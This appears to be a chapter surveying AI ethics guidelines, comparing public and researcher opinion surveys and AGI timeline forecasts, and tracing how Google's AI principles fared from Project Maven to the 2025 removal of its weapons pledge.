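Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched the web and existing lists until April 2019 and found 84 ethics documents. These include the Asilomar principles, the Association for Computing Machinery's statement on algorithms, the White House report of October 2016 and Google's 2018 principles. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Jobin and colleagues grouped the documents' values under 11 headings. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

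Two other studies used smaller collections. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) grouped 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. According to the Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) at Harvard, many of the documents covered all eight. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines. The table shows the share of documents in which each study found the five most common values. The percentages for Fjeld's team come from a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, and Jobin's team counted safety as part of avoiding harm.

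| Value | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Hagendorff, 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Accountability | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Safety | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |

The share of documents that mention privacy ranges from 56% to 97% across the studies, so the figures depend a good deal on which documents the researchers chose and how they sorted them. But the same five values rank at or near the top in every study.

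The organisations agreed much more on which words to use than on what they meant. For some, transparency meant publishing source code, and for others it meant telling people about a system's limitations. Some wrote that only humans can be responsible for what a machine does, while others would hold the AI itself accountable. In Corrêa and colleagues' account of Fjeld's study, a 2018 Chinese white paper treated privacy as compatible with collecting more information than people had consented to give. An Indian government paper proposed a public campaign so that people could give meaningful consent.

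The values can also conflict. Training a system on larger and more varied data is a common way to make it less biased, but that is hard to do while giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found little guidance on which value should take priority.

Nearly everyone endorsed transparency, but companies were less keen on the outside audits that the Association for Computing Machinery had asked for. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions. A company that builds its own tool for explaining decisions still controls what outsiders see, whereas an outside auditor can reveal something embarrassing.

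### Governments and companies compared

Most of these researchers were looking for agreement, but Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looked for differences. They started with 224 documents and kept 112, from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies had issued 54 of these, companies 26, and non-governmental organisations 32, a group that included universities and professional societies. Each document had to be available in English and deal with AI in general, so they left out codes that covered only self-driving cars.

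The team drew up a list of 25 topics and gave each document a score of 0, 1 or 2 on every topic:

- 0 if the topic was absent.
- 1 if the document mentioned it only in passing.
- 2 if the treatment was substantive. The topic had to have its own section or principle, or the document had to do at least two of three things: define the topic, explain its importance, or recommend what to do.

A single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, so short documents did not lose marks for brevity. Two people scored each document separately and then met to settle their differences, which took more than 40 hours in all. Daniel Schiff was one of the two scorers for all 112 documents, which kept the scoring consistent but means that any quirk in his reading could affect the whole dataset.

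The scores produce two measures. *Breadth* is the number of topics a document covers at all, and *depth* is its total score divided by 25.

| | Governments | Non-governmental bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average breadth | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average depth | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length, in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Drafting at least partly open | About three quarters | Similar to governments | About a quarter |
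| Detailed discussion of a law | More than half | About a third | About a fifth |

Companies appear to have written about fewer topics and to have treated them more superficially. The second conclusion is mostly an effect of the arithmetic, as two invented documents make clear:

- An invented company code treats 6 topics substantively and 2 in passing. Its breadth is 8. It scores 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 points, so its depth is 14/25 = 0.56.
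- An invented government report treats 14 topics substantively and 3 in passing. Its breadth is 17. It scores 14 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points, so its depth is 31/25 = 1.24.

The code and the government report cover their topics in nearly equal depth. Dividing each document's total by the number of topics it covers gives 14/8 = 1.75 for the code and 31/17 = 1.82 for the report. The code's depth score is less than half the report's because every missing topic counts as a zero.

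In the real documents, too, companies covered fewer topics but did not treat those topics any more superficially. Schiff and colleagues report in a footnote that when they left out the absent topics, the averages for all three sectors were between about 1.5 and 1.63. A rough calculation from their published averages gives companies a slightly higher figure than governments, 0.76 × 25/12 = 1.58 against 1.02 × 25/16.6 = 1.54.

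Length probably also explains some of the gap in breadth. Under the scoring rule, a short document doesn't get low marks for covering a topic briefly, but it gets no credit for topics that the writers had no room to mention. Schiff and colleagues answer that a company chooses how much to write, and that this choice is itself informative. That is partly fair, but many of the government documents were national strategies, meant to survey everything from schools to factories, and a company's code usually has a narrower purpose. A comparison of documents of similar length and type would be more convincing.

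The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it could not include companies that published nothing. Hagendorff noted that Facebook and Twitter had not yet issued systematic AI guidelines. The 26 company documents therefore probably came from firms that cared more than average about AI ethics, or at least wanted to appear to.

The difference in how governments and companies drafted their documents is harder to dismiss. About half of the government documents came out of broad consultation, with workshops, public comments or many contributors, while about three quarters of the company documents were the work of one organisation or a small committee. The researchers relied on each document's account of how it was written, so they would have misclassified a company that consulted people without mentioning it. It seems unlikely that many companies would leave out something that reflected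 well on them.

The figures on law are less informative, because governments make laws and often wrote these documents to prepare new ones, so they naturally discussed laws in more detail. Companies did better on a related measure in Fjeld's smaller sample. According to Corrêa and colleagues, 88% of the company documents in that sample referred to human rights, against 46% of the government documents. However, those percentages represent only seven of eight documents and six of 13, and referring to human rights commits an organization to very little.

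### What each sector wrote about

Governments gave much more attention to economic growth and unemployment than the other sectors did. Companies concentrated on problems that concern their customers and for which engineers can offer fixes, such as bias and transparency. They also ranked trust and social responsibility highly. Non-governmental organisations covered the widest range of problems and put more weight than companies did on accountability, misuse and misinformation.

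Hagendorff noticed the same preference for fixable problems across all 22 guidelines. The most common values were ones for which technical remedies existed or were being developed, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook already offered software for detecting bias. Yet only two of the guidelines contained any real technical explanation. Hagendorff found a smaller gap between sectors than Schiff and colleagues did. Industry guidelines covered 9.1 issues on average and scientists' guidelines covered 10.8, although the documents ranged from 75 words for Microsoft's principles to more than 100,000 for those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

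The simplest explanation for the different priorities is that each organisation wrote about what it considered its own job, such as unemployment for ministers or its own products for a software company. This left some problems that nobody took responsibility for. Schiff and colleagues point out that companies could express concern about lost jobs and leave the matter to governments. Governments often accepted the losses as an unavoidable result of innovation and proposed education and retraining, but showed much less interest in changing the social safety net.

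Schiff and colleagues are about as critical of governments as of companies. They found that governments were usually more open than companies about their economic motives and sometimes treated ethical problems as obstacles to innovation. Governments were more interested than companies in unemployment, but showed no similar interest in inequality or human rights. The public sector did better on breadth and openness, but the findings do not support a contrast between governments that were worried about AI and companies that just wanted to sell it.

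### AGI in the documents

AGI and existential threats were among the least covered of the 25 topics, along with misinformation, psychological effects and cultural sensitivity. Most documents that raised AGI dismissed it as uncertain or unrealistic and therefore not a current priority. Schiff and colleagues cite as examples a 2018 paper from the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence and the 2016 White House report.

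Corrêa and colleagues found much the same in their larger collection. Fewer than 2% of the 200 documents dealt mainly with long-term dangers. The team classed another 52% as concerned with both the short and the long term, but this category included lost jobs, the environment and autonomous weapons, so it is almost useless as a measure of interest in AGI. One team member made all the final classifications, consulting the others only in doubtful cases.

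Hagendorff thought that leaving AGI out of the guidelines was defensible because the technology was "purely speculative". He added that people without technical experience, such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, expressed fear of AGI more often, while real experts generally found the idea absurd. This is a poor description of the field in 2020, since DeepMind's founders were trying to build AGI and Hagendorff himself conceded that significant parts of the AI community thought it likely. He suggested that guidelines could at least discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research.

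He was also wrong that none of the guidelines discussed AGI. The 22 guidelines he reviewed included the Asilomar principles, five of which concern the longer term, and OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is entirely about AGI. He ranked the charter last because it covered only four of the 22 issues on his list, but AGI was not on the list. Scoring documents against a checklist has this weakness in general, because a document that discusses one danger at length gets a lower score than one that mentions ten.

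The people who had warned about loss of control had mostly asked for research, which a company can fund without mentioning it in a code of ethics, so they may not have been disappointed that the documents hardly mentioned AGI. But very few of the organisations that published principles in the two years after the Asilomar conference took up its call for planning against catastrophic risks.

### An experiment on codes of ethics

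In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether people act on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computing in general, not just AI. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

Every participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Several were adapted from questions that developers had posted online. For each scenario, participants chose one of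 two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or for professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's pollution only during the test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

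Hagendorff's conclusion from the experiment, that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero", is too strong. The researchers had told the control group that ethics mattered at the company, so they were comparing a code with a general reminder rather than with no guidance. They also measured what people expected to do after a few minutes with a document, whereas a real employer can train its staff in a code for years and dismiss people who break it.

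The groups were also too small to detect modest effects. In one scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code (71%) chose the first action, compared with 28 of the 56 without it (50%). Even that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. If the code had changed the decisions of one person in ten, the experiment would usually have missed it. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, although two found no effect.

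The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a published list of values changes engineers' behaviour by itself. In a 2018 statement from NC State, the researchers' university, Emerson Murphy-Hill called it admirable for the association to keep its code up to date, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

The same data suggest that stories of real disasters may work better than principles. When the researchers asked whether the students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may be more careful people anyway.

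### The charge of ethics washing

*Ethics washing* is the charge that an organisation uses talk of ethics to avoid regulation or real change. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) was an early statement of this charge. It argued that both companies and governments often see ethics as an easy alternative to government regulation. Wagner's example, quoted in DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, was a 2018 panel discussion in which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly emphasised how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for that.

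Hagendorff similarly argued that when a company publishes ethics guidelines, it suggests to legislators that the industry can govern itself and that no specific laws are necessary. He borrowed a comparison from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who said ethics had become like a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane.

Some companies did write about regulation in a way that fits the charge. In *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) quote *The Future Computed*, a book Microsoft published in 2018. Microsoft accepted that regulation was important, but wrote that AI had to "develop and mature" first. It expected this to take more than a couple of years and "almost certainly less than two decades", which could have delayed regulation until as late as 2037.

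But a company's motives are hard to establish, and Schiff and colleagues warn against sorting them into sincere and insincere. They distinguish six motives, in three pairs:

- An organisation may want to do good, or to gain an advantage over rivals.
- It may want to plan its own conduct, or to influence the conduct and laws of others.
- It may want to look responsible, or to look like a leader.

One document can serve several of these purposes. A company might lobby against a law because it would cost the company money, or because the company thinks the law is bad. Governments had their own reasons to want attention. In its strategy, Mexico boasted of being the first country in Latin America to join an "elite club", and officials in Qatar hoped that everyone would see their country as a role model.

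There is some evidence that principles led to changes inside companies. SAP, a German software company, was among the first to propose an ethics steering committee and an outside advisory board. Microsoft proposed appointing "Responsible AI Champions" among its staff, an idea that the US Department of Defense later copied. Such posts are more than public relations if the people in them can stop a product, but creating the posts does not by itself give them that power.

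Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was increasing but warned of an opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", in which critics become so suspicious of corporate ethics that they dismiss moral philosophy altogether. These critics need moral arguments themselves, since saying that a company behaved badly depends on some view of how it should have behaved.

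Corrêa and colleagues summarise a more practical defence by Elizabeth Seger, who sees principles as an early stage of law. When a technology is new, legislators do not yet know what to require. Seger argues that public debate about principles helps them decide and brings in local values.

The dates are consistent with this. According to the AI Index, cited by Corrêa and colleagues, the number of AI-related bills that became law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The European Union published ethics guidelines in 2019 and adopted a binding AI law in 2024. But law might have come sooner without the principles, and there is no way to test this. Few of the documents called for law at the time. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of the 200 documents they studied proposed soft law and only 4.5% proposed anything stricter (a document could do both). This is partly because most of the organisations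 had no power to make law, but even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a ministry can use a set of principles to prepare a law while a company uses nearly identical principles to argue that the law is unnecessary. Readers can't distinguish these uses by the wording, but they might by looking for a provision for checking compliance, since an organisation that only wants to look good has little reason to invite an inspector. Schiff and colleagues considered recording in their 2021 study whether each organisation proposed to monitor its own compliance, and whether the monitors would be insiders or outsiders. They dropped the idea, partly because so few of the documents, from any sector, discussed monitoring.

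## Surveys of the public, researchers and managers, and studies of the press

Surveys are better evidence of belief than speeches or published principles, because people answering an anonymous questionnaire have much less reason than executives and ministers to be careful about what they say. But a small change in a question can greatly change the answers.

### The American public in 2018

The most detailed survey of public opinion from these years is Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for it in June 2018. Everyone first read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, from a list that included translation and diagnosing disease. Then 41% said they supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know. Support was 59% in households earning over $100,000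 a year and 33% in those earning under $30,000. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate are less enthusiastic.

A much larger majority, 82%, agreed that AI and robots "require careful management", and only 6% disagreed. The statement is very easy to agree with because it does not specify who should do the managing or what it would cost. Both someone who thinks Google already manages AI well and someone who wants to ban AI could agree with it.

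Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's interest. 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", and 26% in the federal government. People trusted each big company the survey named less than they trusted "tech companies" in general, and they trusted Facebook least of all. In another 2018 survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and used. These figures would have given little encouragement to a politician who wanted to create the kind of agency Elon Musk had proposed to the governors.

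At the start of the survey, before the other questions about AI, each person rated five dangers from a list of 15 that included terrorism, food shortages and extreme weather. They judged how likely each was in the next ten years and how bad it would be. AI ranked among the less likely and less harmful dangers, close to synthetic biology. The likelihoods are not credible, since on average people expected about eight of the 15 disasters within a decade, each hurting at least a tenth of humanity. But the ranking is still informative. Zhang and Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, so they had no obvious wish to find the public unconcerned.

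The same people were gloomier about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028. On balance, 34% expected it to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", with possible human extinction, while 26% expected it to do good. It is odd that people who expected such machines within ten years, and feared them, still ranked AI near the bottom of a list of dangers for that period. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the harm to come later. Perhaps many had never thought about the subject and answered each question separately.

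One part of the survey tested whether warnings from famous people had any effect. Everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a short news article quoting Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. Others read one quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, or one quoting a security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The article quoting Musk slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. The other two made no detectable difference.

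### Europe, and later polls

The statement about careful management came from a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular opinion surveys. *Robots prove popular with Europeans*, in Innovators Magazine, reports that interviewers spoke face to face with nearly 30,000 people in the 28 countries then in the European Union, and that 68% thought robots and AI were good for society. The share who agreed that the technologies needed careful management was 88%, slightly higher than in the United States. Fewer than half of Europeans had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, so many of those who wanted it managed carefully had presumably given it little thought.

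Europeans' clearest fear was about work. *Artificial or human intelligence*, from Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, reports that 72% of EU citizens feared that robots might "steal people's jobs". Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel compared three Eurobarometer surveys and found that Europeans had become more sceptical of robots between 2012 and 2017, according to European Scientist's *Europeans are becoming more sceptical of robots*.

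A newer Eurobarometer, with interviews from April and May 2024, found that 84% wanted AI to be managed carefully to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work (European Commission, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The small drop from 88% means very little, because the new survey was about the workplace.

In the United States, *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a weekly survey with a question very similar to Zhang and Dafoe's. Average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks. Answers to other questions were less favorable. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

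AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half felt the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

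The 22% who opposed developing AI in 2018 and the 64% who thought it was moving too fast in 2026 were answering different questions, so the figures don't show that opposition tripled. A person can support developing AI and also want it to go more slowly. Comparing groups within each survey is a bit safer, since everyone in a survey answers the same question. In 2018 Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, and older people rated nearly every AI problem as more important than younger people did. In 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Different wording alone probably cannot explain why the party and age patterns both reversed.

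### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences to answer a short survey in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to reply. Of the researchers invited, 352 (21%) took part.

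The main question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025. The White House wrote that autumn that general AI was at least decades away, which is consistent with the researchers' 50% estimate but leaves out the 10% chance they gave to the earlier date.

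These dates are less reliable than they look. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the group's answer was 122 years. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so this estimate should have been close to the one for tasks. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

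The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Of the researchers, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. The researchers also read part of an argument by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% considered that problem less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field.

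People could consistently believe that there is a 5% chance of human extinction and recommend working on something else if they thought the danger was 45 years off and a solution would take much less time to find. Otherwise the combination seems strange, because a 5% chance of extinction is enormous. Barack Obama's case for waiting depended on the same assumption about timing. The survey did not ask how long a solution would take.

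The 5% may also not mean much. In a related study, college graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Researchers are more used to numbers, but some may have written 5% to mean "unlikely".

### How the forecasts moved

Researchers' forecasts hardly changed for six years. In the best-known survey before 2016, Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that included some of the people who had answered a 2016 survey by Katja Grace's team. The team repeated its survey in 2022 and, on a much larger scale, in 2023, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

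| Year of survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

The date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Opinions about the danger changed less. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. Between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

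The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The survey's definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to understand and on policies to share their benefits, so the 70% could easily include researchers with no interest in loss of control.

No system meets the strict definition in late 2026, so nobody can yet say whether 2061 or 2047 was a good forecast. The researchers also predicted when AI would manage a few dozen smaller tasks, and many of those dates can be checked. The 2016 group expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and chatbots could do it by 2023. They expected robots to fold laundry as quickly as a shop assistant by early 2022, but the 2023 group thought this still hadn't happened.

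The researchers' biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The 2016 group thought AI would match the best students in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest, around 2050, and would routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals around 2059. In 2023 researchers still expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported.

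More recent forecasts have been no more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar error about programming. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

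Researchers therefore seem to have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and overestimated it in at least one job for robots. The officials who relied on the judgement that general AI was decades away could not have known this in 2016. But researchers' answers already differed depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations, which was a good reason not to base a policy on any single date.

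### What managers reported

Consultancies and software companies ran most of the surveys of managers. They sell help with AI, so they benefit from findings that AI is spreading quickly and that their customers are not quite ready for it.

In 2018 the software company SAS, together with Accenture, Intel and Forbes Insights, surveyed 305 business leaders. Among those whose organisations used AI, 70% said their technical staff received ethics training, and 63% said they had an ethics committee that reviewed the organisation's use of AI.

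McKinsey surveyed 2,360 managers in 2019. Among those at companies that had adopted AI, about six in ten considered cybersecurity a relevant risk, and nearly half said their company was working to reduce it. About four in ten saw a risk that they might be unable to explain an AI system's decisions, and about a fifth said their company was addressing it. Only about a quarter considered unfair treatment a relevant risk, and 13% said their company was trying to reduce it.

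If 63% of companies had an ethics committee and 13% were working on fairness, many of those committees cannot have done much. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of company, and their questions differed. Respondents could easily say yes when asked about an ethics committee, and nobody checked what the committees did. McKinsey asked managers to pick out the particular risks their company was reducing, which made it harder to give a flattering answer. McKinsey had some commercial interest in finding that companies neglected their risks, but its lower figures still look more believable.

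Fairness was among the most common values in the published ethics documents, so the 13% figure suggests that the principles of a few prominent organisations were a poor guide to what ordinary companies were doing. It does not prove that anyone broke a promise, because most of the companies in McKinsey's survey had probably never published such a document. McKinsey's list of risks did not include loss of control, so the survey did not measure how many managers worried about it.

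### What the newspapers printed

Studies of news coverage mostly do not support the idea that the press spread alarm about AI. Sven Koenig had complained that the media gave too much space to celebrities, and Robert Atkinson had complained that Musk and Hawking were demonising AI.

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots that the New York Times published between 1986 and mid-2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. Coverage of both kinds grew rapidly after 2009.

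The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled after the 1980s, but there were only 231 mentions in 30 years, or fewer than eight a year. The counting rule was also lenient, because a paragraph qualified if just one of the three workers who labeled it marked it as a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

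Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft research director, had said in 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI, but his view had little chance to influence the result because the paid workers did the labelling. A bigger limitation is that the articles stop in 2016, before most of the public arguments described earlier.

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. More sources came from industry than from any other group. The researchers concluded that journalists often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI and treated it mainly as a private commercial matter.

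People who mostly read about AI when a company launches a product have little reason to think of it as a matter for parliament. That would fit with the finding that Americans trust tech companies more than they trust their government, but the two studies covered different countries, and neither tested whether news coverage changes opinions.

### Broad concern, low priority

Public concern in 2017 and 2018 was broad but probably too weak to force anyone to act. More than 80% of people in the United States and Europe wanted AI managed carefully, but Americans ranked AI below most other global dangers, and many did not know who should manage it. A government that ignored the subject risked little at the next election. The strongest pressure on a company in 2018 came from some of Google's own employees, who protested against a military contract.

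The public was also mostly concerned about problems other than those Bostrom and Hawking had warned about. When Zhang and Dafoe listed 13 problems that AI might cause, Americans ranked surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy highest. Of the problems listed, they rated a failure of AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity as less important than AI systems that unintentionally go against their users' values, for example by physically harming someone. Zhang and Dafoe think this is because people gave less weight to dangers they considered unlikely.

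Surveys like these cannot show how much people would give up for what they say they want. Zhang and Dafoe came closest when they asked Americans whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made an arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. Opinions held this weakly would probably change in a real political fight over either policy.

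It is also unclear what people had in mind when they answered. In 2018 most Americans recognised AI in robots and driverless cars, but most did not think that Google Search or Facebook's photo tagging used it. Zhang (2021) notes in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as something like a person. Some of the 82% who wanted AI carefully managed may have been thinking of machines they had seen in films.

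AI was slow to become a priority even after ChatGPT. Forecasters expected it to be more prominent in the public's mind in 2025 than it was, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. By the autumn of 2026 it had become an issue in major American political races, partly because of the data centres it needs. AP-NORC asked how important various goals for AI policy were, but did not ask people to rank AI against prices or health care, so the eight in ten who want human control might still vote on other issues. Neither party has much to gain from them yet, because only 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither to do a good job.

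## Company promises tested by events

It is easy to give a speech, publish principles or answer a survey. Better evidence exists for a few companies, because later events made a promise hard to keep or showed whether a stated fear was justified. The best-documented cases are Google's work for the Pentagon, its outside ethics council, the Partnership on AI, and OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2, a text-writing program.

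These four cases are a poor sample of how companies behaved. Most are famous because they caused a public row, while companies that quietly accepted or turned down a dubious contract left nothing to study. Google dropped a contract after its employees objected, so companies can give way to such pressure, but four cases are not enough to estimate how often they do.

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Many employees were not reassured, because the military uses drone footage to find targets.

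In April about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". By June the letter had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends, from a workforce of roughly 85,000. Some employees also resigned. Gizmodo counted about a dozen, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens".

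The contract was small by Google's standards, reportedly about $9 million at first. But it was a way into much larger defence work, potentially worth billions, as Green (2021) notes in *Technology Ethics in Action*. The employees were therefore asking Google to give up a good deal of future revenue.

They got much of what they wanted. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI principles. Besides seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

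- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology with a purpose that contravenes international law and human rights

The weapons pledge was narrower than the one in the employees' letter. Software that labels vehicles in a video does not obviously have injury as its principal purpose, so Google could perhaps have signed up to Maven again without breaking its new rule. Pichai also said Google would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that he did not explain how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

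A more expensive test came within months, when Google withdrew in October 2018 from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. Most observers expected Amazon to win anyway. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence that Google gave up money for its principles than the size of the contract suggests.

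By 2021 Google had dropped its reluctance and was "aggressively pursuing" defence contracts again, in Green's words. It later won a share of the $9 billion cloud contract that replaced JEDI, and then supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

### The end of the weapons pledge

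On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list of AI uses it had said it would not pursue, which had stood for six years and eight months. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the removal came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

Google gave its own reasons in *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as the mobile phone, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow. Google also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and it wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security".

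The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language that left room for weapons and surveillance.

The spread of AI is a weak reason for dropping a pledge about weapons, since a company can refuse to build them however many people use its other products. The argument that rivals will build the technology anyway, which Martin Ford and others had made in 2017, is more serious. Google had also warned in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. But in the same post it had called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, and employees could reasonably have taken that to mean the principles were more than provisional.

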